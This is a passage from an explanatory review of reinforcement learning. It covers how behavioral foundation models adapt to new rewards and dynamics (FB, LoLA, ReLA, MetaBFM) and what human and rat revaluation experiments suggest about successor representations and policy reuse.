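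An unvisited exit scores 6.48. The score for C falls to 6.42 after nine visits, so the agent switches to exits it hasn't tried. It finds the reward of 9 at B within 12 trips, and B's score then stays above all the others. The Q-learning agent that acted at random on a tenth of its steps needed 400 trips on average.

Rupf and colleagues tested the method with FB on 12 tasks for three simulated bodies. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched the performance of FB given 50,000 labelled states. Bendib and colleagues used only about 5,000 labels, which makes the tenfold saving less impressive. The main advantages are that the agent needs no stored states or separate source of labels, and that it earns reward while it learns. These tasks give informative rewards on many steps, and a single rare reward would be harder to find.

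Updating the task vector at every step worked faster than updating it once per episode, but the theory covers only per-episode updates. It shows that the total shortfall over $n$ episodes grows roughly in proportion to $d\sqrt n$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as $n$ grows. The proof assumes exact predictions and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

The agent can also follow a reward that keeps changing if it gives old samples less weight. In one test, a walking robot's target speed began to change after 10,000 steps. The agent that weighted all samples equally struggled to adapt, while one that slowly reduced the weight of old samples tracked the target better. Reducing the weight too fast left the agent so uncertain that it could settle on poor behaviour.

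*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* proposes nearly the same rule and tests it on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent found a good policy after about 100 to 150 steps, which is more samples than it would take to label all 81 cells. That timing partly reflects the exploration bonus, which was set to fade out between steps 50 and 150. When the features recorded only which of nine regions the agent was in, it visited the regions efficiently but had no reason to enter their far corners. Such an agent could miss a reward in a corner, and its features couldn't represent that reward accurately even if it found it.

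### Searching beyond the first guess

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) ask whether a pretrained agent already contains a better policy than the one its fitted task vector selects. It does in the example with the misleading feature, where a positive weight leads to B and a negative weight leads to C. Trying both weights and comparing the returns would reveal the better policy, even if both weights describe the reward badly.

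LoLA starts from the fitted task vector and samples several others near it. It runs each vector's policy from the same state for 100 or 250 steps, adds up the true rewards, and moves the task vector towards those with above-average totals. This resembles planning, but uses the real environment instead of a learned model. It requires resetting the environment to states the agent has visited before, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

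A second method, ReLA, needs no such resets. It keeps the pretrained value predictions and trains a small network to predict the part of the reward that the features leave out:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\phi^\top z_r}(s,a)$$

It then adjusts $z$ to increase the total.

After 20 episodes, LoLA had improved returns by about 10% on average in four standard environments and about 40% on a simulated humanoid. ReLA reached similar gains in the standard environments, but its performance often fell at first, especially in a maze. Adjusting the whole policy network caused much larger drops, and on the humanoid it erased the pretrained behaviour within a few updates. Sikchi and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on these same tasks, so gains on new tasks might be smaller.

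To find out why the first guess was poor, they repeated the search using the fitted reward instead of the true one. This improved returns by about 10% to 15% for two of three pretraining methods. The selected policy was therefore not the best available, even for the reward the agent had inferred. Searching with the true reward improved returns further, so both the policies and the reward fit could be improved.

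Jeen had little success with retraining FB itself. Agents trained first on a small set of random transitions and then on a large, varied dataset did no better than agents trained on the large dataset from scratch. In a separate test, 250,000 more steps of acting in the environment brought no consistent improvement. Searching over a task vector is easier than retraining the policy network because the vector has at most a few hundred numbers, whereas the network has millions. However, the search can find only policies the agent has already learned.

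Rupf and colleagues ran LoLA, which uses online experience to search directly, without a good first guess or special resets. It improved more slowly than their own online method, which uses the link between features and rewards. Direct search makes more sense once the agent has a reasonable guess and the remaining error comes from something its features can't express.

### When the dynamics change too

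All of this assumes that actions keep leading to the same places. Suppose an agent trains on two versions of the four-exit tree, identical except that the two actions at L are swapped. If it can't tell which version it is in, its best prediction for either action at L is an equal chance of A and B. With rewards of 4 and 9 at those exits, going left is worth 0.81 × 6.5 = 5.265. The agent goes left but picks the better exit only half the time, so it averages about 2 points less per trip than the 7.29 available. A single visit to L would identify the version, but an ordinary FB agent has no memory to store that information.

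In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they tested agents in a grid whose cells could be rearranged. Pretrained agents adapted to new rewards when the layout stayed fixed, but performed very poorly when the training data included several layouts. Bobrin and colleagues had identified the problem a year earlier in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, and proposed a version of FB that infers the current dynamics.

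Grigsby and colleagues address this with a network that reads the agent's recent states and actions and summarises them in a context vector. The network learns to infer which action caused a move and to predict a compressed description of the next state. Both tasks are easier if the vector identifies the current dynamics. The agent then treats the vector as part of its state. In the grid, this restored much of the lost ability to adapt, and performance on new layouts improved with more training tasks.

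They also built on BFM-Zero to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to copy recorded human movements under different winds and strengths of gravity. The table shows the average error in joint positions.

| Agent | Conditions within the training range | Conditions outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without wind or gravity changes | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Trained with changes, no context vector | 132.7 | 151.6 |
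| Trained with changes and a context vector | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Within the training range, the agent trained on varied conditions was less accurate than the specialist in the first row, and adding the context vector recovered 72% of the difference. Outside that range, varied training alone cut the error by 22%, and the context vector cut it by only another 4%. Recognising the conditions therefore helped most when the agent had trained on similar ones.

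The full method, MetaBFM, also uses ideas from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt within its first few episodes on a new one. In the grid, a standard meta-learning agent needed many training rewards before it could handle unfamiliar ones. MetaBFM trains on any available labelled rewards and the imagined rewards of a pretrained agent, and adds a bonus for exploring within each new task. It matched supervised meta-learning on tasks like those in training and could also pursue rewards outside that set.

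## Experiments with people and animals

In a revaluation experiment, people or animals first learn which choice brings the most reward. Something further along the route then changes, and they learn about it without returning to the start. Their next choice at the start is a clue to how they stored what they knew. Russek and colleagues showed in simulations that agents that store action values, agents that store successor predictions and agents that plan fail after different changes. The same tests can indicate whether people's predictions also depend on the policy they followed while learning.

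### What each kind of learner should do

Suppose a person has learned the four-exit tree with its old rewards and goes right at S to reach C. For the next few trips, the experimenter starts them at L or R, where they discover one of three changes. In reward revaluation, exit A now pays 8. In transition revaluation, L now leads to C and D, and R leads to A and B. In policy revaluation, exit B now pays 9, which also changes the best choice at L. The experimenter then returns the person to S and asks them to choose, without showing them the result.

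After any of these changes, the person should go left. The table shows the values that four kinds of learner would assign to going left and right.

| Learner | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | 3.24, 4.86 | 3.24, 4.86 | 3.24, 4.86 |
| Successor representation of the old policy | 6.48, 4.86 | 3.24, 4.86 | 3.24, 4.86 |
| Successor representation of a random policy | 3.24, 2.43 | 1.62, 2.43 | 5.27, 2.43 |
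| Planning with a one-step model | 6.48, 4.86 | 4.86, 3.24 | 7.29, 4.86 |

Only the planner goes left every time. Both successor representations fail when the exits swap, because their rows for S still predict the old destinations. The two perform differently in policy revaluation, because a representation learned under the old policy predicts no visits to B.

### Two experiments from 2017

Momennejad and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind, published in 2017. In one, 58 people watched pictures that appeared in two fixed sequences of three, each ending in a reward, and rated which opening picture they preferred. The researchers then swapped either the final rewards or the links to the final pictures, and showed the changed sequences from the second picture onwards. Either swap reverses which opening picture is better. Each person played 20 games, eight with each kind of swap and four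 with no change.

A planner would change its ratings equally after a swap of rewards and a swap of links. People changed theirs more after a swap of rewards (t = 2.89, p < 0.01). But they also changed them much more after a swap of links than after no change (t = 9.05), which successor predictions alone can't explain. They took longer to answer after a swap of links, perhaps because they were doing extra planning.

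In the other experiment, people played an online game in which they chose how to move through the rooms of a castle. Of 115 recruits, 88 learned the task well enough to be included in the analysis. In each condition, they made 39 learning trips, nine relearning trips and then a single test choice. The odds of switching to the better first move were 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The last two conditions did not differ significantly.

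The policy result counts against a simpler explanation, that people plan but learn about transitions more slowly than about rewards. Policy revaluation changes only a reward, so such a planner should pass it. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine successor predictions with planning, and a model that mixed the two fitted both experiments best. But each person made only one test choice per condition in the castle game, so the same averages could come from some people planning and others relying on stored predictions.

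### A larger study with a different result

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) extended the castle game to test whether heavy drinkers rely more on successor predictions, which could look like a subtle form of habit. The 520 participants, half of them high-risk drinkers, searched either a ten-room apartment for cash or a ten-room bar for drinks. They made 24 learning trips, nine relearning trips that began partway through, and five test trips without feedback.

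The researchers also added goal-state revaluation, in which a reward appears in a previously unrewarded room on the way to a small reward. An agent exploring normally should have visited that room fairly often, so an agent using a successor representation should adapt to the change. The table gives the odds of adapting to each change, divided by the odds of adapting to transition revaluation.

| Change | Low-risk drinkers, apartment | All participants, apartment | All participants, bar |
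|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1,192 | 73 | 8.6 |
| Goal-state | 713 | 82 | 7.0 |
| Policy | 765 | 67 | 5.7 |

The ratios come from a statistical model that allows for large differences between individuals, and this can make them much larger than ratios calculated from group percentages. Their direction is therefore more informative than their size, and they can't be compared with the 2.2 from the castle game.

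Low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted to policy revaluation about as well as to reward revaluation. After transition revaluation, they changed their route no more often than they did by mistake in a control condition where the best route stayed the same. Their success at policy revaluation, the most direct test of policy dependence, contradicts the 2017 result. Frequent trips on the poor route during learning can't explain this success, because they took that route on only about 1% of learning trips.

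None of the four algorithms that Musial and colleagues chose in advance could reproduce the pattern. The ordinary successor representation behaved as expected only when it discounted the future heavily, and with weak discounting it failed every revaluation test. Two models added later did better: a planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards, and a successor representation of a random policy.

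A random-policy map, reduced to four possible reward locations and combined with stored action values, fit best. Its score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, averaged 125.8 across all participants, compared with 130.9 for the slow-transition planner combined with stored action values. Lower scores are better, but the advantage is modest and the explanation was devised after the main tests. Response times offer some further support. People answered faster after transition revaluation than after the other changes, and Musial and colleagues argue that planning would not produce this difference. In the 2017 picture experiment, however, people were slower after the links swapped.

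Differences in training may explain why the two studies disagree. In the 2026 game, the first four trips forced people down each of the four paths once. Musial and colleagues suggest that people therefore formed a map in which every path was equally likely, and kept it while learning to prefer one path. In the castle game, people chose for themselves from the beginning, so their maps could have reflected their own habits.

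Four trips are too few for ordinary temporal-difference learning, which carries a prediction back only one step per visit. People might first learn a one-step model and then convert it into a map. They might also use an eligibility trace, a record of recently visited states that lets one outcome update the predictions for all of them. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note that researchers have often assumed one-step temporal-difference learning without testing it against traces.

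More relearning trips could separate the two remaining explanations. With enough practice, the slow planner would learn the new transitions and choose correctly at the start, whereas a stored map would still be wrong about the starting point. Musial and colleagues also argue that people's failure after transition revaluation is evidence against a default representation that updates when the transitions change.

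High-risk drinkers did not rely on successor predictions more than low-risk drinkers did. Both groups adapted less well in the bar than in the apartment. The fitted weight on the map was 0.69 in the apartment and 0.63 in the bar, with stored action values making up the rest. People's choice of strategy seems to depend partly on the setting, even in the same task.

### Rats that explored before the reward appeared

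Rats that have wandered through a maze without food learn the route faster once food appears. Edward Tolman used this effect, called latent learning, to argue that animals build maps of their surroundings. A successor representation can also produce the effect, as it did in simulations by Russek and colleagues. However, how much an animal gains should depend on where it went before the food appeared.

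*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) starts from two older experiments that fit this prediction. In one, Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze on five days, ending each trip at the place where food would later appear. Other rats explored for as long, but the researchers took them out of the maze from wherever they were. The first group later learned fastest, and the second still learned faster than rats that had not explored.

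In the other experiment, Sutherland and Linggard trained rats to find a hidden platform in a pool. Rats that already knew the correct location did best. Rats that had learned a wrong location were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but learned faster and soon overtook them.

Menezes and colleagues reproduced these designs with a simulated agent that used deep successor features. In a 10 × 10 grid, the agent made 50 trips without reward, then 50 with a reward of 5 at the goal. Depending on the condition, the early trips ended at the future goal, at a wrong location, or only when time ran out. Another agent had no early trips. The agent whose early trips ended at the future goal learned fastest, and differences in the stored predictions accounted for the differences in learning. None of the early trips offered a reward, so the predictions differed because of where the trips began and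 ended, not because the agents had different goals.

Part of the advantage may come from how the simulation represented the time that rats spend confined in the goal box. The researchers replayed extra transitions from the goal to itself, except in the condition where trips ended only when time ran out. These transitions raise the predicted number of visits to the goal even if the agent has learned nothing more about the route. In the pool experiment, rats may have searched the wrong place first because they remembered a reward there, since a platform lets them out of the water. Policy-dependent predictions are consistent with the animal data, but other explanations remain possible.

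### Old solutions to new tasks

Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, tested whether people use generalised policy improvement (GPI). In their game, 38 participants chose between four cities, each with fixed numbers of three kinds of gem. The gem prices changed from trial to trial and could be negative. They acted as reward weights, and the numbers of gems acted as features.

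During training, two of the cities were always best. The test prices then made one of the other two slightly better:

| Test prices | Better of the two familiar cities | Best of all four |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 80 | 90 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 160 | 180 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 180 | 200 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 240 | 250 |

A planner with full knowledge of the cities would choose from the last column and average 180 points. An agent that considered only the solutions it had used before would average 165. People received no feedback on these trials, so they couldn't learn the better answer by trying it.

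Participants chose one of the two familiar cities on 69% of test trials, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, so they were responding to the new prices and not just repeating a habit. They averaged 147 points, compared with 77 for random choices.

The task tests a narrower idea than the GPI described earlier. Each trip is one step long, so choosing a city leads to the same features under any policy. An agent with accurate predictions for all four cities would find the best one by GPI, just as a planner would. Hall-McMaster and colleagues instead modelled an agent that remembers and considers only the successful choices. This restriction does not follow from the theorems about GPI.

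A planner with poor memory might make the same choices. People had picked each of the two less rewarding cities on only about 6.5% of training trials, or roughly three times in a block. Those who remembered these cities' gems less accurately reused the familiar cities more often (a correlation of 0.49). Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish reuse from planning with a partial model.

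The researchers scanned participants' brains as they played. They trained a classifier to recognise each city from brain activity during training feedback, then applied it to the test trials. In visual areas at the back of the brain, the classifier assigned an average probability of 28.1% to the better of the familiar cities, where chance was 25%. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in choosing actions, the average was 25.9%. Both regions showed more evidence for that city than for the one that was best overall.

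In the visual areas, the signal remained when the researchers excluded trials on which people chose the city, and it was stronger in people who reused old solutions more. The prefrontal signal did not remain after that exclusion, so it may reflect the choice itself. The classifier could not detect the expected numbers of gems in any of the four regions. This is a significant gap because an agent using successor features needs those numbers to value each city. The brain data therefore support the idea that people bring old solutions to mind, but provide little evidence about how people evaluate those solutions.

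### Different algorithms, similar choices

Choices on the last set of test prices split evenly between the familiar city and the best one. Hall-McMaster and colleagues point out that a universal value function, which generalises directly from similar prices to similar values, could produce this result. Such a function fits the brain data less well, because all four cities should then be candidates. Choices on the other three sets could be explained by a simple rule of finding the most valuable gem and reusing whichever training solution suited it. But that rule doesn't explain why the visual areas briefly represented the less rewarding familiar city.

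Planning with inaccurate transitions can also look like reuse. The supplement to *Beyond model-based and model-free learning* gives an example with two doors. The first leads to a room worth 8, next to a room worth 0. The second leads to a room worth 10, next to a room worth −16. A planner who knows the layout takes the second door. A planner who thinks there is a 30% chance of ending up in the neighbouring room values the doors at 5.6 and 2.2, and so chooses the second-best room without having stored any policy.

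People might also make these choices from memories of single trips. Someone in the four-exit tree might remember going left from S and leaving by A, and separately remember starting at L and finding a reward of 9 at B. If they recall only whole trips from S, they will value going left by the current reward at A. They will then pass reward revaluation and fail policy revaluation, like an agent with a successor representation. The average discounted number of visits across those remembered trips estimates the same row of the table. If they join the two memories at L, they will value going left at 7.29, as a planner would.

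This kind of episodic generalisation could therefore produce either result, depending on how readily people connect separate memories. It could also work alongside stored predictions. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that people might replay memories between the relearning phase and the test to update their successor representation, or consult those memories when making a choice. Researchers can't easily distinguish these possibilities from choices alone. They would need to vary something that affects one process more than the others, such as the time available for replay or how well people remember individual trips.

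Revaluation experiments have ruled out some algorithms but have not identified a single one that people use. Stored action values alone can't explain how people adapt when distant rewards change, and a planner that adapts equally well to every change can't explain why people adapt to some changes much better than others. The remaining algorithms differ in whether predictions depend on the old policy, and the two large human studies have conflicting results on this point.

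Even a firm answer would not show which algorithm a machine should use. In the gem game, people had 1.5 seconds to choose once the cities appeared, and ignoring two of them lost them at most 20 points. That may be a sensible way for a person to save effort, but a computer can value all four cities with 12 multiplications. In the ten-room game, one sweep of value iteration takes about 200 operations, so storing long-range predictions saves little for a machine that knows the layout. The saving becomes important in a building with 10,000 locations, but none of these experiments tested people on anything close to that size.
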